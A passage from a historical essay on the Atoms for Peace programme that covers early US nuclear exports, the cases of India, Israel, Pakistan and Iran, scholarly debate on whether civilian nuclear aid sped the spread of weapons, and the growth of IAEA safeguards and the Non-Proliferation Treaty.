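American officials replied that they could develop safeguards to keep peaceful reactors from contributing to weapons. They also tried to prevent the disagreement from becoming a public defeat. A State Department telegram of 30 April shows that Dulles was due to discuss atomic energy with Molotov the next day and did not want a joint statement revealing that the Soviet Union had rejected the plan. The warning did not delay the programme. Congress changed the law four months later, and by the following August at least 18 agreements were in force.

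American and Soviet experts discussed the problem at a short technical meeting in Geneva in 1955. That October, Dulles told his staff that Bernard Baruch was worried because control of peaceful nuclear energy seemed to have "dropped out of active consideration". According to Farley's memo, an official assured Dulles that it had not. The official said that after the Geneva meeting the State Department still believed it would be possible "in the right circumstances" to control power reactors. He also saw signs that the Soviet leaders shared the American interest in keeping nuclear weapons away from other countries.

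By then, officials knew that the Soviet objection had merit. They could still defend the exports because nobody was about to run a large power reactor on American fuel. The reactors exported in the 1950s were mostly small research reactors, which the Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) lecture on the Acheson-Lilienthal plan also classes as safe. But the United States was using them to prepare countries for nuclear power, so it was only postponing the problem.

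Moscow did not act on its own warning either. In 1955 it announced that it would sell research reactors to its allies, and it later claimed to attach no conditions to the nuclear material it supplied them.

### India

India got the most useful material of the four countries considered here. On 18 May 1974 it tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied with generous financing. The United States provided the heavy water. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. India had its own uranium and therefore did not need to lease fuel from the United States.

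The Arms Control Association reports that the Commission sold India ten tons of heavy water in February 1955, about four years before the reactor was ready. American officials were in a hurry because they expected the Soviet Union and China to compete for India's friendship. India later used American heavy water to make a nuclear explosive. It is not on the 1959 list of countries with agreements for cooperation, so it got the heavy water outside the main system of agreements.

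In May 1955, the United States offered India a standard research reactor deal. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian nuclear programme, turned it down and asked for a power reactor without the main safeguards, which he called "onerous". American officials refused to sell one on those terms. They also refused his request for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions.

In September 1955, a month after the conference he had planned, Rabi told Gerard Smith of the State Department that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it had some plutonium. But the Arms Control Association concludes that American officials never suspected Bhabha of trying to build a bomb. Both accounts may be true, since Rabi was predicting what India would do if it had the chance, while the officials were judging Bhabha's intentions at the time.

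The dollar value of the aid is a poor guide to its effect. Between 1954 and 1974 the United States gave India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants. About three-quarters went to the power station at Tarapur, which did not produce the plutonium used in the test. The heavy water was a much smaller item, but CIRUS could not run without it.

American training also helped. *Distillations* quotes Homi Sethna, who later chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, as calling the first cooperation agreement "the bedrock" of the country's nuclear programme. India also had capable engineers, who had designed and built its first reactor, which started in 1956 on British fuel. The American programme supplied material and training, Canada supplied another reactor, and Indian scientists did the remaining work.

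India described its 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion, a phrase Washington had helped make respectable. In 1959 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had reported to the National Security Council that the nuclear explosions planned in Project Plowshare might make a "significant contribution" to Atoms for Peace.

### Israel

Israel signed one of the earliest agreements, which took effect on 12 July 1955. It received a grant towards a research reactor near Rehovot, which the American Machine and Foundry company built. The reactor produced one megawatt, about a thirtieth of the Indian reactor's power. A reactor's plutonium output depends largely on its power, so this one was not a practical source of material for bombs.

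Analysts generally believe that Israel made its plutonium at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in a much larger reactor that France built. The Arms Control Association lists Israel with India and Pakistan as countries that diverted American assistance to military use, but nearly all its detailed evidence concerns India. The programme more plausibly gave Israel skills, since scientists and operators who had worked on a small American reactor would have found a large French one easier to run.

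The American agreement with Israel covered only what the United States supplied, so it did not stop Israel from buying a reactor from France for Dimona. American officials could inspect the reactor at Rehovot and find everything in order without learning anything about the one at Dimona.

### Pakistan

The Arms Control Association names Pakistan among the countries that had no nuclear programme before Atoms for Peace. Pakistan's agreement under the programme took effect in August 1955. The United States trained Pakistani scientists and later supplied the country's first research reactor, which started up in 1965. Pakistan could not have staffed a nuclear establishment so quickly without this help.

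Pakistan made the material for its first nuclear weapons in a plant it built after India's test. The plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter and heavier forms. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had taken the designs from a European enrichment project while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. *Distillations* attributes Pakistan's arsenal to its Canadian reactor and to scientists trained under Atoms for Peace, but leaves out the centrifuges.

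American officials had known about centrifuges for years. In the 1959 progress report, they noted that a country could use them to enrich uranium with less capital, and that France had offered to buy some from West Germany, presumably for its weapons programme. They could not have stopped this through agreements for cooperation, because the technology was not American.

### Iran

Iran had negotiated an agreement with the United States by February 1957, and it took effect in April 1959. The Soviet Union had also offered Iran nuclear help. The United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, which began operating in 1967, and its first fuel. The programme gave Iran a research centre, trained staff and small amounts of nuclear material.

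Iran later developed enrichment with centrifuge technology from Khan's supply network, so the means of making bomb material again came from outside the American programme. But when Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% in 2010, it said it needed fuel for the Tehran reactor. The need was real, and enriching to that level also brought Iran much closer to weapons-grade material. A research reactor can therefore give a government a civilian reason to acquire a technology that the supplier never offered.

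Of the four countries, India received the American aid that contributed most directly to a nuclear explosion. In Israel, Pakistan and Iran, the decisive technology came from Europe, directly or through intermediaries. American training may still have helped these countries use it, but four cases are too few to show how much this sped up the spread of weapons.

### Why supply ran ahead of controls

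By early 1957, the United States had negotiated 43 agreements that gave it safeguards rights, but had not yet carried out any inspections under them. The State Department and the Commission reasonably explained in their report that there was little to inspect, because no country had yet received a sizeable quantity of enriched uranium. They also admitted that they had yet to solve the practical problems.

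They also noticed a flaw in the policy. The Council had told them to prevent the diversion of fissile material that the United States provided. In their internal report, they wrote that an "equally if not more important" task was to control the new material that other countries would produce with American fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union had made the same point about power reactors. Inspectors began visiting small reactors over the next two years, and officials planned to work out methods for larger and more complicated plants later. Starting with small reactors made sense for inspectors, but the knowledge needed for the larger plants was already spreading.

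The United States hurried partly because Eisenhower had promised so much. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records a discussion of nuclear power abroad on 10 February 1955. Dulles said that the United States had been offering the world a great boon for over a year, and that the country would be in a very serious position if it turned out to be "a dud and a bluff". Cutler answered that it would be "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries that were not advanced enough to use it. Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, worried repeatedly about the cost.

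Eisenhower was impatient with both men. He told them to stress the positive side of the programme and said he wanted to negotiate with Turkey as fast as possible. Turkey's agreement was in force four months later. Strauss defended the Commission by listing what it had already delivered, including the heavy water for India, courses for some 300 foreign students and 200 feet of shelved books. According to the minutes, the discussion of this item was about delivery, cost and security, and nobody asked what would become of the plutonium.

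Fear of the Soviet Union added to the pressure. At the same meeting, Lodge said it would be a terrible mistake to let the Soviets even draw level in peaceful nuclear energy. The Soviets were well behind as suppliers. In 1957, the State Department and the Commission judged that, except in Yugoslavia and Egypt, Soviet offers outside the communist countries had not been a significant challenge. By 1959 the Soviet Union had sent research reactors to five Eastern European allies and China, helped Yugoslavia and Egypt with theirs, and made offers to more than a dozen other countries. The CIA's *The Soviet Union and the Atom*, a study of Soviet nuclear sharing up to 1958, ranked East Germany's programme as the most advanced among the Soviet allies. American officials had started hurrying well before most of this competition arrived, and they said the Soviet Union had copied the American system of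 direct agreements.

Competition with friendly countries was more immediate because money was at stake. Before October 1955, American companies needed specific permission for every nuclear service or material they supplied abroad, even if it was unclassified. The Commission then gave general authorisation for unclassified work. To win orders in Western Europe, it later offered fuel on credit, guarantees against some of the costs of fuel failure, and a ten-year market for the plutonium the reactors produced. British companies had sold power reactors to Italy and Japan, and British officials complained that they could not compete fairly and wanted to avoid a subsidy race.

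American help sometimes worked against American efforts at control. Under NSC 5507/2, the policy of March 1955, countries would ordinarily send their used fuel to American plants for reprocessing, or reprocess it under acceptable international arrangements. By 1959 the United States was giving "substantial technical advice" on Eurochemic, a reprocessing plant that a group of European countries was planning at Mol in Belgium. The policy allowed for a joint plant, which was probably safer than several national ones, but the plant's engineers would still learn how to separate plutonium.

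A buyer who disliked one supplier's conditions could also try another. India had done this successfully, getting its reactor from Canada, its heavy water from the United States and fuel for an earlier reactor from Britain. If the United States alone had insisted on strict inspection, it might have lost the sale without preventing the transfer. Western suppliers therefore tried to agree on common rules. By mid-1959 all the main Western uranium producers except France had indicated that they would require safeguards if the others did, but none had made a firm commitment. American officials reported that the surplus of natural uranium on the market was making agreement increasingly difficult.

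## Whether peaceful nuclear aid made weapons spread faster

India's 1974 explosive depended on American heavy water, so peaceful aid helped at least one country towards the bomb. It is harder to say whether such aid made weapons spread faster overall, because nobody can observe what the same countries would have done without it. Political scientists have tried to address this problem by comparing many countries. Their results seem to conflict, partly because their studies measured different kinds of aid and different outcomes.

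### Capacity, programmes and weapons

A country has technical capacity when it has people, reactors or plants that could contribute to a bomb. It has a weapons programme when its government takes real steps towards building one, and most countries with the capacity never get that far. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) lists 28 countries that had run or started building a power reactor by 2009 but never pursued nuclear weapons. They include Japan, Finland and both Germanys, which all faced serious military threats. From 1954 onwards, 17 countries pursued nuclear weapons, and seven of them succeeded.

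Peaceful aid adds to a country's nuclear capacity almost by definition. Miller points out that testing whether nuclear knowledge in general leads to weapons would be close to tautological, since nobody can build a bomb without it. He cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons. Some research suggests that such countries gain bargaining power and deter threats, but they cannot start a nuclear war. The dispute is mostly about whether aid makes governments more likely to start a weapons programme, and more likely to finish it.

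### Studies that link aid to weapons

The best-known evidence against peaceful aid is Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that aid lowers the expected cost of a bomb, so a threatened government is more tempted to try to build one.

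Fuhrmann found that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the risk that weapons would spread. Training and research reactors made up most of what the United States exported in the 1950s, so his finding applies directly to Atoms for Peace. In his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, he separated the agreements by type. According to Miller, Fuhrmann found that countries with nuclear energy agreements were also more likely to pursue weapons.

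Other researchers studied narrower kinds of aid. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied sensitive assistance, meaning transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical aid on the fuel cycle. According to Miller's summary, both kinds of aid are associated with a higher chance that a country will pursue or acquire weapons.

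Kroenig's category covers little of what the United States exported under Atoms for Peace. It includes French help with Israel's reprocessing plant, as well as the enrichment technology and highly enriched uranium that China gave Pakistan. The United States mostly kept such technology out of its agreements, though its advice on the Eurochemic reprocessing plant came close to falling in the category.

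### How the wish for a bomb can distort the comparison

A government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for nuclear aid, so it may receive aid and then start a weapons programme even if the aid had no effect.

Suppose that 20 countries out of 100 want a bomb. Of these, 40% start a weapons programme whether or not they get aid, and none of the other 80 countries does. The countries that want a bomb try harder to get aid, so 15 of the 20 receive it, compared with 20 of the other 80. A researcher will find weapons programmes in 17% of aided countries and 3% of unaided ones, even though aid had no effect.

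Cautious suppliers can produce the opposite error. Suppose now that aid doubles the risk of a weapons programme, from 40% to 80%, for any country that wants a bomb, but suppliers help only five of those 20 countries, along with 40 of the other 80. The aided group then has a slightly lower rate of weapons programmes than the unaided group, so harmful aid looks mildly protective.

| Imaginary case | Programmes among aided countries | Programmes among unaided countries |
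|---|---|---|
| Aid has no effect, but countries that want a bomb seek it out | 6 of 35 (17%) | 2 of 65 (3%) |
| Aid doubles the risk, but suppliers avoid countries that want a bomb | 4 of 45 (9%) | 6 of 55 (11%) |

A researcher could avoid both errors by comparing only countries that want a bomb. Governments hide that wish, so researchers have to infer it from measurable factors such as a country's rivalries, its recent military disputes and whether it has a nuclear-armed ally.

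Fuhrmann backed up his statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan. In a companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), he examined who gets aid. He found that suppliers tend to help their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies themselves, other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation explained their choices.

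This suggests that suppliers did little screening, so the second error in the table is probably smaller. The first may be serious, because when suppliers help a country to counter a shared enemy, the threat from that enemy also gives the country its own reason to want a bomb. If Fuhrmann's measures of security threats miss some of that motive, his estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

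Selection is probably an even bigger problem for sensitive assistance. Few governments would secretly import a reprocessing plant without some interest in weapons. By one dating, Israel began its weapons programme in 1955, a few years before France helped with its reactor. The French help still mattered, since a country that wants a bomb may never manage to build one alone. Sensitive assistance therefore seems more likely to help countries finish a bomb than to make them want one.

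Brown and Kaplow studied aid from an international agency, which may have had fewer political favourites than a single government. But governments choose whether to ask the agency for help with the fuel cycle, so their motives can still distort the result.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues soon debated Fuhrmann's article with him in *Correspondence* (2010), which appeared in the same journal, *International Security*.

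### Do power reactors lead to weapons?

Miller asked a narrower question than Fuhrmann, looking only at nuclear energy programmes. He counted a country as having one if it had a power reactor in operation or, in his broader measure, under construction. His country-by-year data run from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000. The figures below use the broader measure.

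| Comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row shows a higher rate of new weapons programmes in countries with a nuclear energy programme, but the percentages represent only about four new weapons programmes in those countries and eleven in countries without one. A difference in rates that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. If only reactors already in operation count, the rate is lower with a reactor (0.17%) than without one (0.25%), and the 0.17% represents a single country.

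Miller then tried to control for other causes. He compared energy programmes in one year with weapons programmes that began the next, so that a weapons programme could not have caused the energy programme. He excluded countries while they had a weapons programme, and ran nine models with different measures and controls. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

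He deliberately did not control for cooperation agreements or sensitive assistance. An energy programme might lead to weapons by bringing in such help, so controlling for it would hide part of the programme's effect. Leaving out these controls made it easier to detect any danger from reactors.

After controlling for wealth and industry, Miller still finds, using his broader measure, that countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme. He considers this small next to the effect of having an industrial base, which multiplied the odds by about seven. But he acknowledges that the rarity of weapons programmes limits what the data can show. A rough calculation from his published figures suggests that the evidence is consistent with countries with energy programmes having anywhere from less than half to about four times the odds of other countries. Miller makes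 a good case that power reactors don't usually lead to bombs, but a much weaker one that they add no risk.

The evidence on finishing a bomb is even thinner. Miller counts North Korea as having had no energy programme, because it built its reactors secretly and did not connect them to power lines. If he had counted it as having one, the success rates would be 50% with an energy programme and about 29% without. Using other researchers' lists of weapons programmes, he also found no consistent advantage for countries with reactors.

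### Why reactors might hold a country back

Miller argues that energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. A country that buys reactors has foreign suppliers, visible buildings and usually inspectors, so other governments watch it. The last two rows of the table support this, though the intelligence figures come from only 60 declassified assessments. Analysts overestimated the weapons programmes of countries with reactors 48% of the time, compared with 15% for other countries. Their assessments of countries with reactors were therefore not simply more accurate, but even a false alarm can bring pressure on a government.

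The other restraint is dependence on imported fuel and equipment. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both countries had started weapons programmes before their energy programmes, so they did not seek weapons because they had reactors. Both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, but they also depended on American military protection, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the fuel.

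Sweden's case is closer in time to Atoms for Peace. In the late 1940s, Sweden started a nuclear energy programme partly to make plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, its reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. A reprocessing plant would not pay for itself in civilian use until 1975. Swedish officials concluded by 1963 that reactors running on enriched uranium were more economical, but these produced plutonium less suited to weapons and came with American inspections. Washington was keeping enriched uranium cheap, partly to steer countries towards such reactors. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but American exports seem to have contributed to its decision.

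These results do not rule out that Atoms for Peace helped weapons spread faster, because Miller left out research reactors and training, which made up most of the early programme. A small research reactor teaches people useful skills without making a country's electricity depend on foreign fuel. Miller suggests that this may be why he and Fuhrmann got different results. A government loses far less when its technical aid is cut off than when its power stations shut down.

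The restraints were also weak in the 1950s. The United States toughened its policy after China's nuclear test in 1964, and it imposed no sanctions on France, which had tested earlier. Much of the restraint in Miller's data therefore came from rules that governments adopted after they had begun exporting. He calls the old fear that reactors would spread weapons at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because officials who shared the fear acted to keep it from coming true.

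### Two verdicts from 2003

Fifty years after the speech, Leonard Weiss asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether Atoms for Peace had accelerated proliferation. "The jury has been in for some time on this question," he wrote, "and the answer is yes." Potter, in the encyclopedia entry *Atoms for Peace Program*, agrees that the program made some states' nuclear ambitions easier to pursue.

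Peter Lavoy replied in the Arms Control Association's magazine in December 2003 that Weiss was "correct but somewhat incomplete". Lavoy accepted that India and Pakistan would have had a much harder time building nuclear weapons without the programme. He blamed American officials for failing to enforce their own rules and overestimating their ability to control other countries. But he argued that the programme also produced safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the norm against spreading nuclear weapons, and that these had stopped many more diversions than they had missed.

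Lavoy's examples do not quite support that last claim. He names four successes (Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea) and four failures (India, Pakistan, South Africa and Israel). Miller notes that scholars still debate whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. In some of the successes, controls may have contained a danger that peaceful aid had helped to create.

Lavoy also points out that the number of nuclear-armed states stayed in single digits, despite much worse predictions in the 1950s and 1960s. That is a real achievement, but it does not show that Atoms for Peace was responsible, because governments might have built the same controls without exporting so much first.

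Weiss and Lavoy disagree less than they seem to. Weiss concluded that the aid sped up proliferation, and Lavoy agreed. Lavoy also asked whether the programme's institutions later slowed proliferation, which could be true as well.

### What would have happened without the programme

Defenders of the programme can argue that other countries would have sold the technology anyway, with fewer conditions. Lavoy thinks Eisenhower gave up strict secrecy largely because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer peaceful nuclear aid too. Secrecy had also not prevented the Soviet Union or Britain from building bombs. Canada, Britain and France were willing to help other countries, and by Lavoy's account other suppliers had looser controls than the United States. If Washington had refused to export, some buyers would probably have ended up with similar equipment and fewer inspectors.

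This argument is stronger for 1960 than for 1955, because most of the Soviet competition came after the first American agreements. American exports may have helped cause the competition that people now use to excuse them. The United States itself also released much of the technical information at the Geneva conference in August 1955. Some secrets would have come out anyway, but perhaps later.

Washington also created some of the demand. Lavoy writes that it increased interest in nuclear research in countries that had no programme, such as Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan. In late 1955 nearly two million Indians visited an American exhibit at a trade fair in New Delhi, which had working models and a reactor diagram 30 feet high. A rival supplier might have met existing demand but would not necessarily have advertised on this scale.

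Of the seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons after 1954, India is the only one that clearly used American material supplied in the 1950s to make a nuclear explosive. France chose a reactor design that did not depend on outside supplies. China had no American programme to draw on, and North Korea built its reactor in secret. Israel and Pakistan relied mainly on European technology. South Africa enriched its own uranium in a plant that it justified as part of its energy programme.

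Even India might not have lost much time without the heavy water, since it bought it about four years before it was needed and could have used those years to find another seller or learn to make its own. American training would have been harder to replace, because people take years to become skilled and can then work on any reactor. But nobody has measured how many years that training saved.

American aid most likely brought some weapons programmes forward by an unknown number of years but did little to change which countries eventually got the bomb. A few years could still matter a great deal, because governments were developing the later controls during that time.

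Short of refusing to export, the United States could also have sold reactors only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those from other suppliers. It adopted that condition in 1978, and the other main suppliers followed in 1992. India would almost certainly have refused the condition in the 1950s, since Bhabha objected to safeguards on even a single American reactor and India could turn to Canada instead. Countries such as Pakistan, which had no nuclear programme yet and fewer alternatives, would have been more likely to accept.

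## The inspection agency and the rules that followed

The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in Vienna in 1957 with almost none of the nuclear material that Eisenhower had wanted it to distribute. Over the following decades, inspecting nuclear plants became its best-known job.

### Four years of negotiation

The Soviet Union turned down the fuel bank in April 1954, and on 1 May the United States told Moscow that the agency would go ahead anyway. But a bank without Soviet deposits could not draw down Soviet stocks, so American officials changed the plan. In November Lodge told the General Assembly that the agency might work better as a clearing house, which would handle countries' requests for nuclear material without holding any itself. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's founding statute and then worked there for more than twenty years, traces this change in *History of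 the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The agency published his book, but he is blunt about the agency's failures.

Early in 1955 the United States began drafting the statute with Britain, France and five uranium producers: Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The eight countries planned to set up the agency before inviting others to join. On 18 July, three weeks before the Geneva conference, the Soviet Union agreed to take part in the talks. It joined the drafting group in February 1956 along with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and the twelve countries agreed on a text in eight weeks. Delegates from 82 countries met in New York that September. They approved the statute on 23 October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957.

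The agency's aims under its statute were to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. A Board of Governors from 23 countries held most of the power, with seats reserved for those most advanced in nuclear technology. A country that joined took on only one firm duty, to pay its share of the costs. It did not have to accept inspections unless it received help through the agency, and it could go on trading in reactors without involving the agency. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore found an inspection agency without opening any of their own plants to it.

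Delegates in New York argued most about inspection and which government should represent China. Several developing countries likened the inspection rules to colonialism. Under the draft, the agency could make a country deposit any plutonium it did not need for its reactors, and Bhabha complained that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries they helped. France and Switzerland found a compromise. Thailand then proposed that any country could ask the agency to inspect its own nuclear activities. The more cynical delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would volunteer, but the conference accepted it. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections in most of the world.

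### What became of the fuel bank

Once the Soviet Union had joined the talks, American officials partly revived the bank, and its rules are still in the statute. The agency must accept, store and guard any fissile material a member offers. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235 and Britain 20, so on those figures the American promise to match other members' contributions would have added only 70 kilograms to the first 5,000. The Soviet uranium was low-enriched and could not have been used in a bomb. Even in highly enriched form, it would have been roughly enough for two bombs, since the agency now counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as about enough for one.

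Fischer calls the bank a "technical fix" and thinks nothing would have persuaded the Soviet Union to give up much of its scarce material before both governments had decided to disarm. The pledges support his view, since the Soviet Union could have used the matching offer to force a large American deposit by pledging a large amount itself, and it did not.

The bank also had few potential customers. Fischer recalls in *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, that by 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material and competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined. Many members of Congress also preferred bilateral agreements, which let them choose who received American uranium and keep it from the Soviet Union and its allies. The United States therefore went on supplying most countries directly, and by 1968 the Soviet Union had its own agreements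 with 26 countries. On paper, Mexico and Yugoslavia obtained power reactors through the agency, because they wanted to distance themselves from the real supplier for political reasons, but the equipment came straight from the manufacturer.

The United States also helped keep the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe. In 1958 it agreed to supply Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European countries, and to let Euratom inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, a former American congressman and the agency's first Director General, protested to Eisenhower. The American member of the Board, Robert McKinney, warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

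Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about tying West Germany into a stable Western Europe. Euratom also had a working inspection system, which the agency lacked. The agency's inspectors stayed out of West Germany until 1978. The Soviet Union distrusted West Germany more than any other country, so it had less reason to support the inspectors.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

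Safeguards work like a financial audit. A government gives the agency the design of a plant, so that inspectors know where material enters and leaves and where someone could divert it. The operator records every delivery, shipment and other change in stock, and the government reports the figures to the agency in Vienna. Inspectors then visit to check the records against the material by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and analysing samples. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras.

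The sums never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. In 1967 ten inspectors tested the method at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, on ten tons of used fuel from an American power station. They could not account for just under 0.3% of the material. That was a good result, and a discrepancy of that size is harmless with low-enriched uranium. But a plant that separated 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with the same error would have 15 kilograms unaccounted for, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A careful thief could hide a theft within the error, so large reprocessing plants are much harder to safeguard than small reactors.

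An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the Director General, who must take it to the Board. If the Board agrees, it informs the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its own help, but Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that it cannot impose trade sanctions or use force. Only the Security Council can order those measures, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. In 1946, Baruch had tried to remove the veto over punishing violators.

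### From single reactors to whole countries

In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency postpone setting up a safeguards division, but the proposal lost by 17 votes to 6. The first safeguards system, which the Board approved in January 1961, covered only reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat, which were mostly research reactors. Inspectors normally had to give at least a week's notice and follow routes chosen by the host government, which could also reject any inspector. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway.

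These safeguards covered particular reactors or shipments of fuel, and a supplier could still export without requiring them. In 1962 and 1963 Israel and South Africa notified the agency that South Africa had delivered ten tonnes of uranium oxide to Israel. Israel promised to use the material peacefully, but no inspector tracked it.

In June 1963 the Soviet Union suddenly began to support safeguards. The French nuclear official Bertrand Goldschmidt attributed the change to the thaw in relations after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had also helped China towards a bomb and then fallen out with it. Fischer thinks the main cause was worry about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Agreement then came quickly, and the Board extended the rules to reactors of any size, to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. In mid-1964 the agency had safeguards agreements with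 11 countries, covering 36 reactors. By mid-1970 it had agreements with 32 countries, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

When the United States decided to hand its bilateral inspections over to the agency, every partner except Japan at first objected strenuously. The partners were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and worried that the agency might send someone from a hostile country. They gave in because they still needed American fuel and equipment. This is some of the best evidence for the view that a supplier can gain influence over safety by being generous early, although the United States used that influence about eight years after signing the first agreements.

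France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. A system that followed individual shipments could not stop a country that built its own plants, so governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

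| Articles | Duties of states without nuclear weapons | Duties of the five nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Never make or acquire nuclear weapons | Never hand them over or help other states make them |
| III | Accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use | Require safeguards on exports, but no duty to accept inspection at home |
| IV | Share peaceful technology if able to | The same |
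| VI | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | The same, though only they have weapons to give up |

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. This turned Eisenhower's offer into a treaty obligation. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for this help and the promise of disarmament in Article VI.

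The duties differ most in precision. A state without weapons has to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of starting to negotiate one, and inspectors then check its fuel by the kilogram. Article VI has no deadline, numerical targets or inspectors. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so states without weapons could threaten not to renew it. They lost that leverage in 1995, when they agreed to make the treaty permanent.

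In 1971 the agency adopted new rules for the treaty. They covered all the nuclear material in a country, but in practice inspectors checked the material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. North Korea became the second country found to be violating its agreement. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a government reports much more, including uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. It also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take dust samples, which can reveal undeclared work.

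Governments settled for rules they could all accept, which were weaker than the best ones available. Röhrlich makes this point about the whole system in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay prompted by calls for a similar agency for AI. She also thinks that in proposing the agency, Eisenhower was claiming leadership and trying to make nuclear technology look legitimate despite its risks.

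### Did the promise bind the United States?

The Atoms for Peace brand made it harder for the American government to stop exporting nuclear technology. In 1956 American officials had grave doubts about whether anyone could devise effective safeguards. John Hall, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's international work, asked whether the United States should give up its announced aim of spreading peaceful nuclear technology, and concluded that it should not. Fischer explains that stopping would have embarrassed Eisenhower badly, and that officials expected less careful suppliers to take over. Some defenders of Atoms for Peace argue that the brand eventually restrained the government, since advertising its generosity and care gave others a standard to hold it to. Hall's decision is the earliest good example of the brand's influence, and it counts against their argument.

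Recipients later used the promise in a similar way. Congress tightened American export law in 1978, which Fischer treats as the end of Atoms for Peace. Countries that wanted the technology could answer that Article IV entitled them to it. Iran has long defended its uranium enrichment on the same grounds. Article IV does not mention enrichment, so governments can disagree about whether the right includes it.

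The United States was the largest contributor to the agency's budget, which paid for most inspections. Spending on safeguards rose from $354,000 in 1965 to about $1.3 million in 1970, a trivial sum compared with the cost of the American weapons programme. The United States also let the agency practise inspections at four American reactors in the early 1960s.

The United States had more trouble with the highly enriched uranium it had sent abroad. Despite the usual 20% limit on enrichment, the fuel it supplied for SAFARI, a South African research reactor, was 90% enriched, which is weapons grade. In 1978 the United States began paying to develop less enriched fuels so that operators could convert their reactors, and from 1996 it ran a long-term programme to take back used American-origin fuel. Both projects made the world safer, but they mostly repaired an earlier policy, and the government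 would have had a strong interest in recovering bomb material even without Eisenhower's speech.

None of these obligations limited the American arsenal. The stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, the year before the treaty opened for signature, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the 1980s. Inspection came after many of the exports, since the first agreements for cooperation took effect seven years before the agency's first inspection. Fischer writes that for nearly forty years the agency was "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race". In the 1990s the United States began placing some surplus military material under the agency's supervision, which was close to what Eisenhower had proposed. By then both governments had decided to cut their arsenals for other reasons.

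### The bargain in 2026

Members of the treaty meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended in New York in May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The last conference to agree on one was in 2010 (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

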